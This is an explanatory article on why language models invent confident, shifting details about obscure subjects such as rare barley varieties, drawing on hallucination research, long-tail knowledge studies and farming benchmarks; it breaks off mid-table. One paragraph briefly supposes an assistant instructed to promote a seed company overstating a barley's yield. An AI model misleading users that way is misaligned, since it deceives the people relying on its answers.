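# Why language models invent confident, inconsistent details about obscure subjects such as rare crop varieties

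## What does it look like when a model invents facts about an obscure subject?

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. An assistant asked for the capital of France will almost certainly give the right answer. But when the question is about something few people have written about, such as a minor barley variety or a computer scientist's birthday, the answer may be just as fluent and specific, but false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. On obscure subjects, the details also often change when someone asks the same question again.

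In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt told the model to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Three attempts are too few to estimate an error rate. But a person has only one birthday, so at least two of the three different dates must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing the correct one. Each reply was a real calendar date in the requested format, so a reader who saw only one would have had no sign of a problem. The prompt also let the model decline to answer, but the model gave a date all three times.

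Kalai and colleagues also asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, with no web search involved:

- GPT-4o, then available through ChatGPT, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002.
- DeepSeek's R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005.
- Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007.

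Every title and year is wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001), but the answers broadly resemble the real details. All three titles belong to roughly the right field, and GPT-4o missed the year by one.

The dissertation test is weaker evidence of guessing than the birthday test, in which one model contradicted itself. In the dissertation test, three models contradicted each other, but models with different training could each have a settled wrong answer and repeat it every time. OpenAI's web article on the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, describes one widely used chatbot giving three different wrong titles. That would be stronger evidence, but the table in the paper has one title from each of three models.

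The *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with a new example, the question of what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. DeepSeek's answer was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude's answer described a closed-end investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, whose supposed name doesn't have those initials. None of the three answers included "I don't know" or a question about where the user had come across the letters. OpenAI says that GPT-5, a later model than GPT-4o, hallucinates significantly less, especially when it reasons before answering, but still does it.

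### A barley that does not exist

Details about crop varieties are easy to invent because questions about them have a predictable form. A variety has a breeder, a year of release and a parentage, which is the older varieties the breeder crossed to get it. Anyone who has read a few seed catalogues could write a convincing entry for a variety they had never heard of.

"Aldmoor" is an invented name, meant to sound like a British barley variety. The July 2023 edition of the OECD's *Cereals*, an international list of cereal varieties, has no barley of that name (its entries go from Aldebaran straight to Aleksa), though one list can't prove that no grower ever used it. Suppose a user asks an assistant about Aldmoor three times, each in a fresh conversation, and gets these profiles.

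| | Breeder | Year of release | Parentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Hexley Plant Station, Norfolk | 1987 | Archer × Carat |
| Second answer | Carrow and Dene Seeds, Fife | 2004 | Braemar × Cassata |
| Third answer | North Wold Institute, Yorkshire | 1996 | Belgravia × Concerto |

All three profiles are made up for illustration and are not the output of any model. The six parents are real barley names from the OECD list, but the breeders, years and crosses are fictional.

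Each row looks plausible by itself, and the problem is visible only when the rows are compared. A user who asked once and got the first row would have a breeder in a plausible county, a believable year and two parents that appear in a real register. Checking the parents might make the user more confident, though it would confirm only that Archer and Carat exist, and nothing about Aldmoor.

Aldmoor is an extreme case because there is no right answer. More often, the variety is real but very little has been written about it. This is harder for the user, since some of the details may be true. A model might get the country right and the breeder wrong, much as GPT-4o was close on the dissertation's year but far off on its title.

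### How the answer gets written

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose the reply has reached "Aldmoor's year of release is". Tokens that begin a year get nearly all of the probability, because a year usually follows those words. If nothing in the training text ties Aldmoor to a particular year, the probability may be spread over many years, with none far ahead.

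The software then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random according to the model's probabilities. A token with a probability of 10 per cent is chosen about one time in ten. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the software picks the most probable token nearly every time, and at a high one it picks less probable tokens more often. Asking the same question again in a fresh conversation, known as resampling, repeats the process with new random choices, which is how the answer can change from 1987 to 2004.

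Sampling one token at a time explains why the model's answers differ from each other, but not why it had no good answer or why it gave one anyway. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue against blaming this procedure for the false answers. They point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that the paper's mathematical account of why models err doesn't depend on next-word prediction.

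Those two questions belong roughly to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The result is a base model, which continues a document with likely text. For a catalogue entry, that means catalogue details. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers often use this stage to reduce hallucinations too, by teaching the model to decline to answer or say it doesn't know when it is unsure. This is called abstention, and the prompt in the birthday test instructed the model to do it if in doubt.

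Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights (the parameters set during training), without searching the web or reading a document. The dissertation test relied only on parametric knowledge. An assistant that looks up Aldmoor in a variety register is doing a different task and can go wrong in different ways.

### Confabulation and other errors

People now use "hallucination" for nearly every mistake a model makes. The programmer Simon Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* quotes the digital-literacy writer Mike Caulfield, who in September 2025 called the term "nearly worthless" because it had spread from outright invention to any error or imperfect summary. Some researchers prefer the narrower word "confabulation". In medicine, it describes patients who fill gaps in memory without meaning to deceive, so using it also compares models to people.

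*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, a machine-learning group at the University of Oxford, describes confabulation as making something up for "no reason". A confabulation is a hallucination whose content is arbitrary, so it tends to change when the same question is asked again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). This makes the narrower term useful, because repeating the question is a way to test for it. The three birthdays fit the definition, and so would the three Aldmoors. OATML separates confabulation from other errors because there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind them all, and different mechanisms need different remedies.

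Unlike an invented detail, a common falsehood is learned from the training text. Suppose an old seed catalogue printed the wrong release year for a real barley, and dozens of websites copied it. A model trained on those pages may give the wrong year every time, so asking again won't expose the error. OATML therefore lists facts that a model has learned wrongly among the errors its detection method will miss.

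Models also make mistakes about material they have in front of them. In May 2025 Willison asked GPT-4.1 mini to describe a PDF with one white page and one black page, and it described a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a cat. (The full-sized GPT-4.1 described both pages correctly.) The right answer was in the document, so a gap in what the model learned in training can't explain the error. In a subtler case from December 2024, Google's search summaries announced a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot and release date taken from a fan-fiction wiki. Some of Willison's readers objected to calling this a "hallucination", since the model had summarised the page it received. Willison agreed that it was not the classic kind, in which the false details come purely from the model's weights, and blamed the larger system for not allowing for unreliable sources.

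Deliberate deception is a separate case in which, roughly, the model can produce the right answer but gives a false one because something in its training or instructions favours it. OATML sensibly puts "deliberate" in quotation marks, since it is hard to say what intention would mean in a language model. For example, an assistant instructed to promote one seed company might overstate a barley's yield but give the correct figure without those instructions. The false answers about Aldmoor need not involve deception, because there is no true breeder to hide.

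Some errors are hard to classify under these definitions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it returned 2 or 3, and other assistants went as high as 7. The correct count is one. The answers varied as the birthdays did, but no fact was missing from the training text, since the word was in the prompt. Researchers call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the Aldmoor profiles would. So an answer that changes when the question is repeated is a sign that the model has no stable answer, but it doesn't show why. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring this kind of uncertainty, includes the cause in its definition of confabulation,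 which occurs when a model answers without enough knowledge to support the answer. The miscounted Ds easily pass OATML's test, but it is doubtful that they fit this definition.

A model can also repeat the same invention consistently. In July 2025 Adrian Holovaty, who runs the sheet-music service Soundslice, worked out that people kept trying to import a plain-text form of guitar notation because ChatGPT had falsely told them the service supported it. Enough users got the same false answer that the company decided to build the feature.

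## Why are crop varieties and other rare subjects hard for a model to learn?

Aldmoor is a fictional barley, so it has no breeder. Officials have usually recorded who bred a real barley and when, but there are a great many varieties, little has been written about most of them, and much of that text never reaches a model in a form it can learn from.

### The paper trail of a variety

Variety Finder, a database of variety names run by the European Union's Community Plant Variety Office, holds more than 1,625,000 records from 74 countries, according to CPVO (2026). About 40 per cent come from national lists and 30 per cent from registers of breeders' rights, which let a breeder control the sale of a new variety. The rest come from commercial registers, trademarks, plant patents and other lists. A barley on five national lists can account for five records, so the number of distinct varieties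 must be a good deal lower.

Single registers give a cleaner count. The office had granted 70,467 rights by the end of 2025, and 31,798 of them were still in force, so more than half had lapsed. Barley accounts for 1,903 of the 87,727 applications since 1995. The EU's common catalogues list the varieties that growers may buy anywhere in the Union. An undated count by SEMAE, the French seed-trade body, puts the total at more than 23,000 varieties of agricultural species and 21,000 of vegetables.

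Genebanks, which store seed and other plant material, hold 5.9 million samples, many of them duplicates, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Finalization of the Third Report on the State of the World's Plant* (2024). About 1.5 million are landraces and other traditional varieties that farmers have selected and kept over generations. Many of these never had a breeder, a release year or a deliberate cross, so a question about their parentage may have no answer even though the plant is real.

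The genebanks' records have large gaps. They give a country of origin for only about 70 per cent of the samples. In the 70 countries that reported on trait data, staff had described the traits of 30 per cent of their holdings, and most such data is not public. FAO's *The Third Report on the State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources* (2025) calls progress on documentation "rather limited". Mali, Uganda, Cuba, Nepal and Papua New Guinea are among the countries that reported still needing a working documentation system.

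Even when a crop variety is recorded, the record may be a single line. An entry in the OECD's list of cereals, for instance, has a name, a country and a code for whoever maintains the seed. It doesn't give the variety's parents or history, so a model trained on it has little to connect the name to.

A register of crop varieties can be online and still be missing from the text that crawlers collect. Crawlers, which supply much of the text used in training, are programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. They generally don't fill in search forms. One search index's saved copy of the European Commission's *Plant variety portal* contains only a list of species, empty search boxes and the words "No records found", though a person could have searched for a barley variety and got an answer. Variety Finder, another variety database, also requires users to create an account.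 Developers can obtain databases by other routes, so a gap in a crawl doesn't prove that any particular model lacks the data.

Trial reports and breeding papers have more detail, but many of them are PDFs, which have to be converted into clean text. To build *SeedBench*, a test of language models on seed breeding, Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 308,727 publications in English and Chinese. Cleaning removed 86 per cent of the material as noise, duplicates or irrelevant text. The English share rose from 63 to 75 per cent because the conversion software read English more accurately. Developers who convert PDFs for training face the same problem, and they are most likely to lose the local-language reports.

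The language of a question can change a model's answer even when the model has learned something about the subject. Veselý (2025), in *Using LLMs for Descriptions of Plants, Insects, and Fungi*, reported tests by Kindwise, a company that sells plant and insect identification software. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o mini described the leaves of the African climber *Combretum coccineum* as opposite in English and alternate in Czech. The Czech answer was wrong about both the leaves and the fruit. When Ying and colleagues asked GPT-4 how researchers had measured the activity of a rice gene, it named the correct laboratory method in English and a different one in Chinese.

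Variety names also make learning harder, because a variety can have several names and can share a name with something else. The EU portal has separate fields for a variety's official name, its name in a catalogue, and its synonyms. The rose that English-speaking gardeners call 'Peace' is 'Madame A. Meilland' in France and 'Gloria Dei' in Germany, so text about one plant can look like text about three. Naming rules generally stop breeders from reusing a name within a species or its close relatives, but a barley and a lettuce can share one. Breeders also often choose existing words, such as Concerto and Belgravia, two of the barleys in the Aldmoor table. A concerto is also a kind of musical work and Belgravia is a district of London, and nearly all the text containing those words has nothing to do with barley. Ying and colleagues list confusion between similar or identical gene names among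 the main errors in their test, and variety names can cause the same mistake.

Finally, sources can disagree even when all are correct. The "year" of a barley variety might be the year of the application, the grant of rights, the first national listing or the first sale. The "breeder" might be the person who made the cross, the institute that employed them, or a company that bought the breeding programme ten years later. A model trained on all of these has several partly supported answers and no reliable way to select the one a user wants.

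### How accuracy rises with the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested the link between rarity and error. They searched several models' training data with software that recognises people, places and things in text. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about who bred a barley variety, they would count the documents that mention both the variety and its breeder.

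BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when around ten documents in its training data mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, and more than 55 per cent when around ten thousand did. This count is crude, since a document can mention a variety and a breeder without saying that the breeder produced the variety.

Questions about rare subjects might also be harder for some other reason. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, then trained another after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, while both models did badly on those that had few. This is much better evidence than the correlation, because only the training text changed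 and the questions stayed the same.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a different measure of rarity, the number of monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. They created roughly 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, covering 16 kinds of relation such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The models' accuracy rose with page views for nearly every kind of relation.

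Page views are a less direct measure than Kandpal's because they count readers rather than the text a model learns from. The test also leaves out the rarest subjects, since everything in it had a Wikipedia page and most barley varieties don't. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

### Whether there is room for the facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model can store, which helps test whether models forget obscure barleys because they run out of space. They generated biographies of invented people, choosing birth dates, birthplaces, universities and employers at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Then they trained models of different sizes on the biographies and calculated how much of that information each model had stored.

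The models stored roughly 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about a thousand times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared a hundred times. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences, which can only be memorised because they have no pattern to learn. The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures measure somewhat different things, but they are close enough for a rough calculation.

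Suppose a variety's year is one of 64 possibilities, its breeder one of about 1,000, and each of its two parents one of about 2,000. Picking out the right values takes

$$\log_2 64 + \log_2 1000 + 2\log_2 2000 \approx 6 + 10 + 22 = 38 \text{ bits.}$$

Storing the breeder, year and parents for all 1,625,000 records in Variety Finder would take about 62 million bits, or about 31 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. That is less than half of one per cent of a model with 7 billion parameters. Storing the names as well might double the total, but a fairly small model would still have room for all of it.

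A barley variety that appears in one register line and two trial reports falls far short of a hundred exposures in training, let alone a thousand. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing in a lot of low-value text, which is common on the web, reduced the storage of useful facts, by as much as twentyfold in one setting with a hundred exposures per fact. Their models were small and their biographies tidy, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a commercial model, but rare facts are probably no easier to learn from real web text than they were in the experiment.

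In early tests, making models bigger did little to improve their answers about rare subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions in Mallen's test, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15 per cent right, one with 20 billion got 16 per cent, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 got 19 per cent. Larger models improved almost entirely on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend across the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match human accuracy on questions about rarely documented subjects, over a million times as many as the largest models had.

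That extrapolation has not held up well. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in the benchmark. The models still failed disproportionately on long-tail facts, though in many cases they had stored the fact and failed to recall it. So newer models store much rarer facts than older ones did, though they still do worse as facts get rarer, the pattern Kandpal and Mallen found. But a benchmark needs facts that its makers can check against published sources, which favours well-documented subjects. If a barley's parentage appears in one scanned trial report, it may be among the 2 to 5 per cent of facts that those two models had not stored, or outside anything the benchmark measured.

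### What a model can work out from the category

A model that has learned what barleys are generally like can often guess some facts about a variety without having learned them individually. For example, most barleys are sown in either spring or winter, and most are used for malting or animal feed. The breeder, year and parents are harder to guess because they depend on what particular people did, and general knowledge of barley doesn't narrow them down very far.

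This example, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. A model knows that a list of 1,000 barley varieties has the make-up below, but it knows nothing about any single entry.

| Attribute | What the model can go on | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sowing season | 700 of the 1,000 are spring barleys | 70% |
| Breeder | The largest breeder produced 150 of them | 15% |
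| Year of release | The busiest year had 50 releases | 5% |
| Both parents | 100 possible parents make 4,950 equally likely pairs | 0.02% |

If these four guesses are independent, a model that knows nothing about any individual barley has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right, but about a 76 per cent chance of getting at least one right. This is why invented profiles tend to be partly right.

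Mallen and colleagues also found in their own data that models did well on some relations without apparently having memorised them. For example, a person's name often suggests their nationality, and when a question had few possible answers, as with colours, models tended to give the most common one. For such relations, a high score is weak evidence of what the model has learned about the individual subject.

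The line between the two kinds of attribute isn't fixed, because a variety's name can reveal its breeder. The barley Maris Otter and the potato Maris Piper came from the Plant Breeding Institute near Cambridge, which stood on Maris Lane. Companies such as KWS now put their initials in front of variety names. A model trained on enough of these names can infer the breeder of a variety absent from its training data, but it still can't infer the variety's parents.

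In Kindwise's tests, models did well on common organisms, but for rare species they "strongly hallucinated" and added statements that are true of almost any species, such as that it contributes to biodiversity. Error rates fell when the prompt let the model choose what to include instead of demanding specifics such as distribution or uses. Veselý doesn't report the size of the drop, and the company has a commercial interest in the descriptions. But the drop is what one would expect if a model that is free to choose keeps to details it can infer from the family or genus. A question about a crop variety's breeder, year and parentage removes that choice and asks for the details that are hardest to infer.

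### Tests on farming and plants

SeedBench is the published test closest to the subject of crop varieties. Ying and colleagues asked 26 models 2,264 questions, with rice as the main crop. More than a third of the questions were about varieties, including their breeding history, traits and suitable growing areas. GPT-4 averaged 62 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3 63.

Those averages are hard to interpret because they mix questions that a model must answer from memory with questions that come with the source text. The separate scores, given here for models that saw no worked example first, are much more informative.

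| Task | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, from memory | 60.5 | 72.5 |
| Multiple choice, with the source text | 100 | 100 |
| Fill in the blank, from memory | 21.4 | 29.3 |
| Fill in the blank, with the source text | 87.9 | 87.9 |

Both models could find the answer nearly every time when they had the passage in front of them, so they understood the questions well enough. When they failed from memory, they either hadn't learned the fact or couldn't retrieve it. Of the two memory tasks, picking the right option from a list was far easier than producing the answer. A user who asks who bred a barley variety gives the model no list, so it faces the harder task.

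The multiple-choice score counts correct answers, while the fill-in-the-blank score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the wording matches the reference answer. A correct answer in different words therefore scores lower, and a wrong answer can earn some credit for matching words. GPT-4 also wrote the questions from the source passages, with experts checking them afterwards, and reworded them for the version with the passage attached. These limitations could not plausibly account for a gap of 60 points.

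In SeedBench, models scored highest on where in the cell a gene's product ends up, averaging 58, and lowest on which other genes a gene controls, averaging 37. The comparison is unfair because the easier topic had no fill-in-the-blank questions, so the gap can't simply be put down to a cell having few compartments to guess from and a great many genes. Three models with extra training on plant science or farming also did worse than the general ones. Ying and colleagues suspect that the specialised training had damaged their ability to follow instructions.

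*AgriEval* (2025) covers farming more broadly, with 14,697 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese university examinations. The 51 models tested averaged 41 per cent, and the best, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, scored 63 per cent. On a sample of 1,500 questions, three experts with doctorates averaged about 71 per cent, nearly five points above the best model's score on the same sample. The experts scored lower on questions outside their own specialities.

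The researchers also sorted 200 of GPT-4o mini's mistakes by cause. Most came from missing knowledge, and only 8 per cent from misunderstanding the question. Asking models to work through a problem step by step raised scores on numerical questions by about 10 points on average but lowered the overall score by about 3.5. That makes sense for facts of this kind, since a model can't work out a name it hasn't learned. Calderon and colleagues found that extended reasoning helped newer models recall facts, but in those cases the facts were already stored.

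Language made a large difference again. Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and trained mainly on English, scored 43 per cent, while Qwen2, a Chinese model of almost the same size, scored 63 per cent. The gap may reflect both how well each model reads Chinese and what each had learned about Chinese farming, but the test can't separate the two.

The two benchmarks give different results for larger models. In SeedBench, Qwen2.5 scored 54.2 with 14 billion parameters and 52.6 with 72 billion. *AgriEval* also describes diminishing returns beyond 14 billion, but its scores for the same family keep rising, from 48 per cent at 7 billion to 50 at 14, 56 at 32 and 60 at 72. Examination material appears in many textbooks and lecture notes, so a larger model has plenty of text to learn from. The material in the papers behind SeedBench is less widely repeated. This difference would fit what Mallen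 and colleagues found, though SeedBench relies on matching wording, which could also hide a real improvement.

All the models in these two tests date from early 2025 or earlier. Current models would very probably score higher, so the results are best read as evidence of which parts of farming are hard for models, not of how well a current assistant would do.

In the UC Rice Blog post *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions*, a rice adviser at the University of California asked ChatGPT which insecticides growers could use against armyworms in California's water-seeded rice. Of the six it named, only lambda-cyhalothrin was in use in the state's rice. The others were not used in California, were not for armyworms, or were no longer on sale. As with the invented barley profiles, ChatGPT named the right kind of thing, but which insecticides a grower may use depends on the crop,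 the pest, the state and the year.

This was an informal test, and the article gives neither a date nor a model version, so one in six should not be read as an error rate. But the test illustrates a second problem with rare subjects, which is that facts go out of date. There may be decades of favourable text about a product withdrawn five years ago, and only a short notice of its withdrawal. The same is true of a barley variety that is no longer on the national list.

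*Don't ask an AI for plant advice*, an undated article from Tradescantia Hub, describes a registrar's test of Groot, a GPT-based "plant doctor" on a plant seller's website. Tradescantia Hub is the official registration authority for cultivated varieties (cultivars) of *Tradescantia*, a group of popular houseplants. When the registrar asked which body registers *Tradescantia* cultivars, Groot named the American Tradescantia Society, which has never existed. Groot said the society was founded in 1997, and on repeated attempts gave 1954, 1975 and 2007. The registrar acknowledges that Tradescantia Hub had only recently taken on the role, so the correct answer may have been too new to appear in the training data. Before then, the correct answer was that no such authority existed.

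The registrar also asked where *Setcreasea purpurea*, an old name for a purple-leaved *Tradescantia*, was first published. Three attempts produced three different citations, dated 1775, 1857 and 1832. The correct citation, long settled, is a 1955 article by B. K. Boom in a Dutch botanical journal. As with a barley's parentage, nobody could work this out from general knowledge, and probably few web pages mention it.

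Groot did much better on broad questions. It put *Tradescantia* in the right plant family and correctly described it as native to the Americas with about 75 species, though it added a common name, "waxtrades", that nobody uses. It went wrong again on a single species, giving *Tradescantia zebrina* five green petals and three stamens, when the flower has three pink or purple petals and six stamens. That plant is a very common houseplant, so even when millions of people are familiar with a subject, particular facts about it can be thinly documented.

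The registrar was openly looking for failures, so the article can't show how often they occur. Its questions also concern a registration body, species and botanical names, not the attributes of named cultivars. SeedBench, AgriEval and the rice check don't fill that gap, because none of them involves asking a model several times for the breeder, year and parents of each variety in a named set. To do this well, researchers would draw varieties from a register, from the famous to the barely mentioned, count the documents about each one as Kandpal and colleagues did, and score the guessable attributes separately. Without such a study, the case that models invent the parentage of obscure barleys because too little has been written about them rests mainly on experiments with people, places and trivia questions.

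## Why does a model trained on true text still produce false details?

If a barley's breeder is missing from the training text, the model lacks that information, but the gap doesn't explain why it names a breeder anyway. A model can repeat errors from its training text, such as a wrong release year in an old catalogue, but it would give some false answers even if every sentence in that text were true. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved this for a simplified setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

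### Predicting a sentence and asserting it

In one example, Kalai and Vempala describe a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write that. But if the same program writes whole sentences about strangers' lunches, nearly all of them will be false. Its predictions are as good as before, but readers now take them as statements of fact.

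Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, scores the model only on how well it predicts text. For a barley absent from the training text, a good prediction spreads the probability over many possible release years, as in the Aldmoor example. The false statement arises when the software picks one of those years and prints it.

The 2024 proof concerns what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which follow no rule that a model could learn from other examples. Examples include what someone ate for lunch and which two barleys a breeder crossed. It is a systematic fact that 572 is less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule from other numbers. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

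They also made the setting easy for the model. Every document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the documents are independent samples from one source, and the facts never change. Real training text is much messier, so errors that are unavoidable in this setting should be at least as common outside it.

### Generating an answer and checking one

The 2025 paper reaches the result differently, by considering the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this task, though imperfectly. A statement counts as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold, and as an error otherwise.

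Kalai and colleagues then imagine an exam for this checker. Half of the exam consists of valid statements, each appearing as often as it does in the source of the training text. The other half consists of plausible errors, all equally likely. They prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a statement it generates is false.
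- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the exam that the checker gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. Their ratio is small when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, which is the checker's threshold. δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in this group and the share of the training source that does.

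The factor of 2 comes from the way the exam divides its marks. A false statement above the threshold has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the exam, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice that weight. The checker's other mistakes are true statements below the threshold. If δ is small, the model produces statements below the threshold about as often as the source does. Each true one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be false.

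Suppose a barley variety was released in one of 80 possible years, so 79 are wrong, and "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer. The source always prints the true year. The table applies the inequality to four imaginary models to show how its terms interact.

| What the model does | Checker's mistakes | δ | Minimum error under the bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over the 80 years | 50% | 0 | 97.5% | 98.75% |
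| Always gives the right year | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong year | 50.6% | 1 | None | 100% |

For the model with no information, the bound comes within about a percentage point of the real error rate. The bound doesn't constrain the model that always says "I don't know", because that model's output looks nothing like the source, which makes δ as large as it can be. The last model is wrong every time, though the bound would allow an error rate of zero. So the inequality accounts well for scattered guesses, like the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday, but it doesn't explain why a model would settle on one false answer.

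A checker can also fail for reasons other than missing facts. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" are a similar case. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the letters, and DeepSeek's R1 counted correctly by spelling the word out first. A better model can fix errors like these, but it can't recover a barley's parentage from text that never mentions it.

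### Why training keeps δ small

The bound matters only if δ is small in real base models. Pretraining adjusts a model to minimise its cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. The penalty is large wherever the model gave the actual text a low probability.

Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every statement above the checker's threshold by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. If those statements make up a share *p* of the source and a share *q* of the model's output, the cross-entropy changes by

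$$-p\log s + \log(qs + 1 - q).$$

At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this expression is q − p, and its size is δ. For example, if confident statements make up 70 per cent of a model's output but only 60 per cent of the source, reducing their probability slightly will lower the cross-entropy. Training makes improvements of this sort, so few should remain by the end. This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training succeeds, which isn't guaranteed for any particular run.

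The same penalty makes a base model less likely to write "I don't know". Suppose a catalogue entry gives the release year of a barley the model has never encountered. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 80 possible years, the penalty is log<sub>2</sub> 80, or about 6.3 bits. If it puts 90 per cent on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 10 per cent over the years, the penalty is about 9.6 bits. Catalogues contain years and hardly ever contain "I don't know", so training favours guessing a year.

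Adding true sentences that say "I don't know" to the training text would help less than one might expect, because a calibrated model would learn to say it about as often as it appears in the text and would still guess the rest of the time. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues conclude from their analysis that error-free text with plenty of such sentences would not resolve most hallucinations, though they call it natural to conjecture that it would.

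There is fairly little direct evidence on calibration. Both papers reproduce charts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which show that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was much worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. But choosing between four answers is very different from writing a barley's history, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the charts show a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

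The word "calibrated" can also mislead, because in these proofs it means that a model's output matches the frequencies of its source. An assistant that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar barley has a large δ, although its answers are more honest than a base model's guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### Counting what the training text left out

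Calculating the bound requires knowing how many facts the training text left out, which Alan Turing found a way to estimate from the text itself. Suppose someone reads 1,000 catalogue entries, drawn at random with repeats allowed, and 200 varieties turn up exactly once. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next entry describes a variety the reader hasn't seen is 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent.

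Each of the 1,000 entries would have been new to someone who had read only the other 999 if its variety appeared nowhere else in the pile. This is true of exactly the 200 singletons. The quantity being estimated is the missing mass, which Kalai and colleagues define as the probability that a new example is absent from the training sample.

Roughly 20 per cent of the source consists of facts missing from the training text, so about 20 per cent of a calibrated model's output will be statements that weren't in that text. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so if there are 79 false years for every true one, nearly all of that 20 per cent will be false. The facts that appear once in the training text serve to estimate the share that is missing. The model may well have memorised them, in which case its errors fall mainly on facts that never appeared.

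Kalai and colleagues make this precise with what they call the Arbitrary Facts model. Each question has a fixed list of possible answers, and one of them is picked at random to be correct, independently of every other question. The training text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". Their Theorem 2 (Theorem 3 in *Nature*, with the same formula) states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

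$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. |E<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the question with the fewest. The square-root term allows for random variation in which facts reached the training text.

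For release years with 79 wrong options, the second term is 2/79, or about 0.025. The table assumes a singleton rate of 0.20, an illustrative figure not measured from any real training set.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for luck | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None (the formula gives −0.15 − δ) |
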